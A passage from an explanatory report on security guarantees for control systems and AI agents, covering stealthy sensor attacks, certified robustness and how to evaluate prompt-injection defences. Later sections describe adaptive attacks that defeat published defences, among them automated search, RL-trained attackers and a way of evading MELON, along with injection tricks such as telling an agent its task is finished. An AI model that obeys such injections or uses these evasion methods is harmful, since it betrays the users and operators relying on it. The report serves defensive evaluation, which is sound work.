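for some *a* between 0 and 1. Here *x* includes the machine's state, the controller's internal state and the estimation error. The 3 stands for three influences of limited size: sensor noise, outside disturbances and the residual the attacker controls. As with the tank, the pushes form a series that fades, so *V* eventually settles at or below (3 − *a*)/(1 − *a*). If *a* is 0.8, for example, that limit is 11. For each *a*, optimisation software can find the smallest ellipsoid that meets the condition.

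Murguia and colleagues measure security by the ellipsoid's volume, which indicates how much freedom the attacker has, and by its distance from dangerous states, such as a pressure above a vessel's rating. The distance is a better indicator of harm, because a large ellipsoid may extend only in harmless directions.

The engineers can then redesign the controller, the estimator and the alarm to shrink the ellipsoid. The table below shows the tradeoff for the tank. The engineers vary the fraction of the residual that the estimator uses, and each time set the alarm to the lowest threshold that causes no false alarms.

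| Fraction of residual used | Alarm threshold | Greatest error without attack | Greatest error under stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 3.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.88 |
| 0 | No alarm needed | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Giving the thermometer less weight makes the estimator less accurate in normal operation but harder to mislead with false readings. Giving it no weight works tolerably here only because the tank settles by itself. Murguia and colleagues point out that, for any machine, an optimiser whose only objective is to shrink the ellipsoid will give the sensors no weight and remove the controller too. They therefore require the redesigned system to meet set performance standards when it is not under attack.

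### A numerical example with three sensors

Murguia and colleagues apply the method to a simulated system with three states and three sensors. Danger begins when the first state falls to −15. The redesign in the table is meant to minimise the ellipsoid's volume.

| Falsified sensors | Volume, original → redesigned | Distance from danger, original → redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151 → 117 | 8.07 → 9.12 |
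| 2 | 454 → 145 | 4.20 → 10.15 |
| 3 | 219 → 131 | 8.60 → 10.77 |
| 1 and 2 | 953 → 456 | −2.38 → 5.15 |
| 1 and 3 | 280 → 137 | 6.85 → 9.23 |
| 2 and 3 | 2,063 → 236 | −6.67 → 9.74 |
| All three | 4,300 → 1,394 | −23.01 → −1.88 |

A positive distance proves that no stealthy attack on those sensors can reach the danger zone. If the distance is negative, the ellipsoid overlaps the danger zone, but attacks may still be unable to reach it, because the ellipsoid is larger than the reachable set inside it. Murguia and colleagues explain this, yet they treat the original design's negative distances as proof that dangerous attacks exist. When the attacker controls all three sensors, the redesign comes close to guaranteeing safety but does not guarantee it.

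Each redesigned figure also comes from a controller tailored to one attack, but the engineers would not know in advance which sensors an attacker will choose. The controller tailored to sensors 1 and 3 gives a volume of 137 if the attacker falsifies those two, but 86,603 if the attacker falsifies only sensor 2. The controller tailored to all three sensors keeps the volume below about 1,540 in every case, so it gives the best worst-case bound.

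The engineers could instead assign a probability to each attack and minimise the average volume. With one set of probabilities, which gives zero probability to an attack on all three sensors, this method selects the controller tailored to sensor 1, with an average volume of about 1,140. If the attacker did falsify all three sensors, the volume with that controller would be 29,992.

Engineers can also use the metrics to choose which sensors to protect. With the original controller, a company that could secure only one sensor should secure sensor 2, which leaves the attacker with the smallest volume and the greatest distance from danger. After the redesign, the choice depends on the metric, because securing sensor 2 still gives the smallest volume but securing sensor 1 gives a slightly greater distance. Distance is the better guide if the engineers have identified all the dangerous states.

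### Watching the commands

Falsified readings cause damage only by changing the commands that the controller sends. In *Safety monitoring under stealthy sensor injection attacks using reachable sets*, Escudero, Chong and colleagues (2023) therefore monitor the commands. They calculate which states the machine can reach under a stealthy attack while remaining safe, and then the set of commands consistent with those states. A command outside that set reveals that an attack is driving the machine towards danger. They tested the idea in a simulation of three connected tanks.

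The monitor needs only one signal, which gives an attacker fewer ways to interfere with it. However, a command inside the permitted set does not prove that the machine is safe. Escudero and colleagues note that stealthy attacks often cannot do severe damage quickly and instead work over a long period, for example by making equipment age faster. A designer who lists only sudden disasters as dangerous states would miss this harm.

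### Keeping a margin for perception error

Reachable sets tell engineers how far a given design can stray. A *control barrier function* helps a machine choose actions that keep it inside a safe region. The function *h* is positive inside the region, zero at its edge and negative outside. Software allows only actions under which *h* falls slowly enough:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α*h*

As the machine approaches the edge, *h* approaches zero, and so does the rate at which *h* is allowed to fall. When the ordinary controller outputs an action that would break this rule, the software substitutes the nearest action that satisfies it.

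Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and *h* is its distance from the wall in metres. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may travel at up to 5 metres per second from 10 metres away, and at up to 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away. But if its camera overstates the distance by 2 metres, the robot will still be moving at 1 metre per second when it touches the wall.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin for such errors. If the estimate *x̂* can be wrong by up to ε, the rule becomes

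rate of change of *h* at *x̂* − ε(*c*₁ + *c*₂|*u*|) ≥ −α*h*(*x̂*)

The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ reflect how sharply the safety condition changes between states, and |*u*| is the size of the action. Larger actions may need a larger margin because their effect can depend on the exact state. For the robot, *c*₁ is 0.5 and *c*₂ is zero, so with ε = 2 metres its speed limit in metres per second is half the amount by which the estimated distance exceeds 2 metres. It may travel at up to 4 metres per second when the wall appears to be 10 metres away, and it must stop when the wall appears to be 2 metres away.

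Dean and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They first gave the measured tilt a constant error of 0.2. The vehicle left the safe region under the ordinary barrier rule but stayed inside it under the new one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the vehicle's position and tilt. In the successful camera run, the vehicle stayed safe even though the largest error, 0.201, was slightly above the 0.2 that the proof assumes.

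The main difficulty is finding ε, because the proof needs a limit on the error in every state the machine might visit, whereas machine-learning researchers usually report average errors. Dean and colleagues use a simplified model in which the possible error falls as the number of training examples from similar states rises, so engineers should collect more images wherever the safety margin is small. This approach covers ordinary errors, but an attacker who puts a fake object in front of the camera can cause a much larger error than any in the training data.

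A bound on stealthy attacks could in principle supply ε for machines with simpler sensors. For the tank, ε would be 2.5 degrees. Dean and colleagues do not cover estimators that use past readings, which they leave to future work, so combining the two methods would need a separate proof.

If ε is too large, the software may find no action that satisfies the rule. A common remedy is to let it break the rule by as little as possible, which keeps the machine running but gives up the guarantee.

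### Handing over to a simpler controller

*Runtime assurance* is a way to use a controller that is too complex to verify, such as a neural network. Engineers pair it with a simple backup controller that they have verified, and a monitor switches control to the backup when needed. The switch has to happen while the backup can still bring the machine to safety.

Suppose a delivery robot moves at 4 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared, so the robot needs 4 metres to stop. If the monitor checks the distance every half second, the robot may travel another 2 metres before the backup takes over. If the distance estimate can be wrong by 2 metres, the monitor must switch to the backup when an obstacle appears to be 8 metres away. The neural network's quality doesn't affect this calculation, so an attacker who completely controls the network still can't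 make the robot hit the obstacle.

The calculation depends on the distance estimate, so if an attacker can make the sensor overstate distances by 5 metres, the robot may be only 3 metres from the obstacle when the backup starts to brake. The monitor and backup should therefore use a sensor that the attacker cannot easily reach, preferably one that works on a different principle from the camera.

The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. A delivery robot can usually stop, but an aircraft cannot, and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

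### Certified labels for images

*Randomized smoothing* provides a guarantee about a neural network's output without analysing its inner workings. Software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and uses the label the network gives most often. An attacker's small change to the image makes little difference, because adding noise to the altered image produces much the same range of images as adding noise to the original.

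*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that the label cannot change if the attacker alters the image by less than

*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the probability of the most common label and *p*B is the probability of the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. As *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains, replacing *p*B with 1 − *p*A gives a simpler and slightly more cautious formula, *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*A). With σ = 0.5 and *p*A = 0.99,

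*R* = 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16

No method that uses only these probabilities can certify a larger radius. In practice, software estimates *p*A from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

A radius of 1.16 allows only a small change to an image. It limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value in the image. If each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes each of its values by 1, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73, which is outside the radius. An attacker who spread the change evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels could alter each value by only 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The guarantee therefore covers faint alterations, perhaps including some like the one to the advertisement that misled a screen-operating agent.

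### Certified totals for a sequence of decisions

A robot makes many decisions in a row, and a false observation early can affect all the later ones. An attacker can also adjust each falsification to what has happened so far. Researchers have extended smoothing to a *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses actions from observations.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) describes two of the main methods. One is policy smoothing, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2021. It adds noise to every observation and assumes that the attacker's total changes over the whole run stay within a budget τ. Kumar and colleagues prove that an attacker who adapts during the run can do no better than one who uses the entire budget to change one value at the first step, so the mathematics used for a single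 image also applies here.

The result is a bound on the agent's total reward. If the agent earns at least *C* with probability *P*(*C*) when nobody interferes, then under attack the probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(*P*(*C*)) − τ/σ)

where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. Suppose a robot earns at least 100 points in 99% of noisy runs, with σ = 0.5.

| Attacker's budget for the whole run | Guaranteed chance of at least 100 points |
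|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2.0 | 5% |

If the reward is never negative, a 63% chance of at least 100 points also guarantees an average of at least 63. Repeating the calculation for several values of *C* gives a better bound on the average.

The other method, CROP, which Wu and colleagues published in 2022, can also certify individual actions. It averages the agent's estimate of each action's value over many noisy observations. These averages cannot change quickly as the observation changes, so a wide gap between the best action and the second best guarantees that a small falsification will not alter the choice. To certify the total reward, CROP can search through the ways an attacker might change the agent's actions.

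A guaranteed average reward does not guarantee safety. A robot that averages at least 63 points might still crash in some runs, so the designer needs a separate limit on crashes.

The budget also covers the whole run, so an attacker who shifts one reading by 0.5 at each of 1,000 steps needs a budget of 0.5 × √1,000 ≈ 15.8, far beyond the end of the table. The tank's bound is much better suited to such an attack because it limits the residual at each step but not the attack's duration.

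### Results from 2025 and 2026

*CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems that make policy smoothing hard to use. The guaranteed reward falls rapidly to zero as the attacker's budget grows, and the added noise makes the agent perform much worse. Earlier researchers trained agents on noisy observations. The paper's method, CAMP, also trains the agent to keep a wide gap between its preferred action and the alternatives, so that small falsifications are less likely to change its choice. A second network, trained in the usual way, acts as a reference that keeps the training stable. CAMP achieved up to twice the guaranteed average reward of earlier methods. It applies to agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

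Li and colleagues consider designers who care about bad runs as well as the average. They certify a score that lowers the average reward when results vary widely:

score ≈ average + (β/2) × variance

A negative β means the designer dislikes risk. If rewards follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, a β of −0.05 gives a score of 100 − 0.025 × 400 = 90.

Agents were also trained with different values of β, independently of the value used to judge the finished agent. Agents trained to be somewhat risk-averse generally had better guarantees than agents trained only for a high average reward, especially against attackers with large budgets. Beyond a certain point, more caution made the guarantees worse because the agents gave up too much reward. This happened in standard simulated tasks and in a problem about when to replace a machine.

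*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far the sensors' behaviour can differ from the assumed model before an agent's performance falls by more than a designer is willing to accept. This helps a buyer who knows what performance is necessary but not what an attacker can do. The buyer still has to judge whether real attackers would stay within the calculated limit.

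### Where the assumptions fail

The reachable-set calculations assume linear equations. Suppose the tank actually keeps 81% of its heat difference each hour instead of 80%. When the estimate is 40 degrees above room temperature, this adds 0.4 degrees an hour to the error and raises the limit under attack from 2.5 to about 4.7 degrees. Engineers would probably notice such a mistake at normal temperatures because the alarm would keep sounding. But a linear model can be accurate in normal conditions and wrong in the unusual ones an attacker wants to create. Engineers can allow for this by treating the model's possible error as an extra disturbance, which makes the bound looser.

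Murguia and colleagues also assume that the system has run without interference long enough for the estimator to settle, so their calculation does not cover an attack that begins when the machine is switched on.

Smoothing assumes that the attacker makes only small changes to the observation. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 shifts the observation by a distance of about 17, while the certificate covers distances only up to 1.16. An attacker can also put a cardboard figure in the road. The certificate doesn't cover this attack because the camera records the scene accurately and the observation isn't falsified. A second kind of sensor, such as a heat sensor, might expose the figure.

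An attacker who doesn't mind being detected could send the tank's controller an absurdly cold reading, which would set off the alarm but also turn the heater up to full power. Hashemi and colleagues note that an obvious attack gives operators a chance to prevent further damage. The damage done before they respond depends on the machine's physical limits. If the heater can add at most 12 degrees an hour, the water will rise from 60°C to about 64°C in the first hour and 67°C in the second, and will level off at about 80°C even if nobody responds. A heater too weak to boil the water therefore limits the harm from every false reading, including those that set off the alarm.

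Caution can keep a robot from doing its job, and an attacker can exploit this. The robot with a 2-metre margin cannot reach a charging point on the wall unless it has a more accurate sensor for the final approach. A robot that stops for anything resembling a person is safe from one kind of attack, but someone with a cardboard figure can keep it from making any deliveries.

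## Testing a claimed bound

A vendor may describe either a guarantee or a good test result as "0% attack success", so an evaluator has to find out which it is.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried to break published defences but excluded CaMeL and other systems that fix a plan in advance. In most of their scenarios, an attack on such a system would have been certain to fail, because the planner finishes before the attacker's text arrives. They suggest testing these systems on tasks whose steps depend on untrusted data.

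Tests can still expose a faulty guarantee. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran five fixed attacks against CaMeL with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and an average of 1.71% succeeded. An evaluator should read the logs of the successful runs. The guarantee is false if even one attack added a tool call, but it still holds if the attacks only changed values inside the plan, because it never covered that harm.

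### The order of work

The evaluator should check the assumptions first, because a false one can make every later result meaningless. For the refund agent's $5,000 daily ceiling, this means confirming that every refund passes through the payment software, that the agent cannot read the payment credential, and that nobody can change the ceiling from the agent's machine.

The next step is to try to break the enforcement code without using the model. A script can take the model's place and request a refund of $201, a negative amount, a second refund on the same order, or ten refunds at once when only $200 remains under the ceiling. The ceiling is supposed to hold even if an attacker fully controls the model, so the script should be able to send any request the model could. If the code is correct, no email can cause refunds above the ceiling, and the shop can change models without repeating this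 step.

The evaluator then attacks the model, adapting each attempt to the defence. This shows how often attackers can cause the harm that the code still permits. The results are statistical and may no longer apply once the model or the attacks change.

The last step is to measure how much harm the attacks caused and how much legitimate work was lost. The harm figure should come from a record such as the payment ledger, because automatic scores can mislead. One of Nasr and colleagues' attack programs got high scores just by repeating a target phrase many times, so the team checked all their attacks by hand.

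To measure lost work, the evaluator runs honest tasks with and without an attack. An agent can complete the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In one test by He and colleagues, a model trained with a defence called SecOPD completed 92.5% of users' tasks under attack, but 30% of the attacks succeeded. The evaluator should therefore also report the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task without doing anything the attacker wanted.

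### What a clean test can prove

Suppose an evaluator sends the refund agent 1,000 emails with hidden instructions to pay a refund, and none succeeds. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which means *p* ≈ 0.003.

If the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of tests with 1,000 attempts would be clean. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% the 95% upper confidence limit. After *n* clean attempts, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

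At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. A clean test of 1,000 attempts therefore cannot rule out a 95% chance of success for an attacker who makes the same number of attempts. The table shows how many clean attempts are needed to rule this out.

| Clean attempts | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries, at that limit |
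|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

These limits assume that the attempts are independent. If the 1,000 emails were 100 rewordings of each of ten tricks, and each trick either always works or never does, the evaluator has made only ten independent trials, which raises the upper limit from 0.3% to 26%.

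The limit also covers only attacks like those in the test. If the test used only emails with hidden instructions, the result doesn't show whether the limit holds for forged photographs.

### Attackers who know the defence

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to them. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

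The team used four methods. In their search attack, one language model rewrote an injection, another scored the result, and a program chose which earlier attempts to improve. The search could use up to 800 queries per scenario. They also trained attacker models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for attacks that worked. For one defence they used gradients, which show how small changes to the input affect the model's output. Finally, they ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

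The table gives the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The fixed attack is a standard one from that benchmark. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The next four defences are filters, and MELON compares two runs of the agent.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed → adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed → adaptive | Clean tasks completed: Gemini, GPT |
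|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 74%, 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 75%, 76% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 73%, 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 39%, 42% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 39%, 54% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 72%, 77% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 59%, 61% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 58%, 66% |

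GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, even with no defence, so its zeros are not evidence that the defences work. The adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of the undefended scenarios. On Gemini, PIGuard stopped more adaptive attacks than any other defence, but the agent completed only about half as many clean tasks.

Defences that retrain the model did no better. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% in its original evaluation to 96%, and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat another such defence, StruQ, in every case. The three remaining defences also failed. Data Sentinel uses a secret test phrase to detect injections, while RPO and Circuit Breakers defend against users who seek harmful content.

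Human attackers did better than the search program. On the 29 scenarios that both attempted, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every one. Individual submissions often failed, and only 0.2% to 0.3% worked against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching. But one success was enough to beat a challenge, and the participants beat every challenge in the contest.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones resist injection much better, but the May 2026 tests of invented permissions described earlier showed that adaptive testing is still necessary. Nasr and colleagues cite Google's 2025 work on defending Gemini as an earlier example of attacks by search. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that the company trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses this attacker to find weaknesses before releasing models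 widely.

### Thousands of attacks, few methods

Developers often collect the attacks that work and retrain the model to resist them. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. They ran two attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% of the tasks and collected 4,282 working attacks, while PISmith succeeded on 68.75% and collected 7,132.

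The researchers retrained copies of the model on each collection, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of correct behaviour. They then tried three new attacks on each copy, using 40 AgentDojo tasks, and recorded the success rate of the most effective attack. They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
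|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on the larger of the two collections was easier to hijack. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the largest gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps are only one or two tasks. Two equally robust agents, each tested on 40 independent tasks, would differ by eight or more hijacked tasks about one time in ten. Zorz adds that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates do not represent ordinary use.

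He et al. suspect that the generators kept reusing a few methods, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both generators were designed to encourage variety but measured it by differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

To test this explanation, the researchers used a language model to identify the method behind each attack. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the methods found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two rounds.

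The researchers' own generator, in the PIPETTE system, earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a new method. Its score reached about 0.60. It also collected 8,299 attacks, more than either rival. Copies of Qwen3-4B trained on these attacks had worst-case rates of 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with imitation. A large collection can therefore produce a strong defence if it contains enough different methods. But the collections also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that variety caused the improvement.

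The complete PIPETTE system adds a training method meant to preserve useful work. After this training, Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86%. Attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of tasks across three other trained models. On one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger attack had succeeded 92.5% of the time before training.

However, those attackers used a small model and had no instructions specific to PIPETTE. The same attack succeeded 12.5% of the time against an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, while Nasr and colleagues' stronger search succeeded 96% of the time against a 70-billion-parameter version. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests PIPETTE might also do worse against a stronger attacker.

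### One attempt and many on recent models

Some developers publish injection results in *system cards*, the safety reports they release with new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much repeated attempts can raise an attacker's success rate. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and a series of 200 succeeded 78.6%. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards.

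If each attempt on the screen had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have reached 79% after eight attempts. The actual rise was much slower, which suggests that attempts succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. Evaluators should therefore report results for each scenario as well as the average.

Later models did much better. *Section 8* of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.43% for computer use. On a general injection benchmark, the rate was about 0.1% after one attempt and 4.8% after 100. With extended reasoning, the 100-attempt rate rose to 6.1%.

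Claude Opus 5 improved on this again. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, states that Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

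No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the 129 scenarios, which is impressive but does not establish a bound. If the scenarios were a random sample, attacks of the same kind could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. Other kinds of attack can succeed much more often, as Gong and colleagues found when they aimed for plausible wrong answers.

OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 also depend on how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for injections sent directly in chat, but higher rates for those that arrive through tools and external content. The higher rates matter more for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

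### Combining a measured rate with a cap

Suppose the refund agent passes the test of 1,000 emails with hidden instructions, and attackers then send 1,000 similar emails in one day, each about a different $200 order. If the true success rate is no higher than the 0.3% limit, the expected loss is at most

1,000 × 0.003 × $200 = $600.

This average does not require the attackers' attempts to be independent. It does require their emails to be like those in the test.

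If the attackers switch to forged photographs, the measured rate no longer applies. The agent in the earlier example paid half of all forged claims, so 1,000 claims would cost the shop $100,000 if the $200 limit on each order were the only protection. The daily ceiling would limit the loss to $5,000 a day. It still works against the new attack because the payment software applies it to every refund, whatever persuaded the agent to pay.

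The ceiling also makes the shop's estimates less sensitive to guesses about new attacks. Suppose the shop expects 1,000 false claims a day and thinks there is a 1% chance on any day that the claims will include forged photographs. Without the ceiling, the expected daily loss could be 0.99 × $600 + 0.01 × $100,000 = $1,594. With the ceiling, it is at most 0.99 × $600 + 0.01 × $5,000 = $644. If the chance of the new attack were 5%, the expected loss could be $5,570 without the ceiling but at most $820 with it.

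### Signs of a false bound

Buyers have reason to doubt a claim that rests on a fixed set of attacks. In a comparison from late May 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on one kind of connection to outside services. Google's card for its Gemini 3 models gave no injection results, while Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use and included repeated attempts. OpenAI has since said that its latest models already saturate commonly used robustness tests, so a near-perfect score on one is weak evidence.

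The buyer should also ask how often the same attacks succeeded against an undefended system. In He and colleagues' tests, their stronger adaptive attack succeeded against undefended Llama-3.1-8B on only seven of 40 tasks, and on one after PIPETTE training. On most of the tasks where the attack failed after training, it had also failed before.

Without a utility figure, readers may not notice that a defence works mainly by stopping the agent from doing its job. In the same study, PromptGuard held one attack's success rate on Qwen3-4B to 0.24%, lower than PIPETTE's 1.43%. But PromptGuard discards any tool result it flags as suspicious, along with any information the user needs from it. Under that attack, the agent completed only 16% of users' tasks, compared with 32% with no defence and 58% with PIPETTE.

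The claim may also depend on a component that the vendor hasn't listed. MELON, for example, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON flags the call as the result of an injection. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second request, so the secrecy of that request belongs in the list of assumptions. Nasr and colleagues' search program succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about how the defence worked. Given a full description, it wrote injections that told the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if it was summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.
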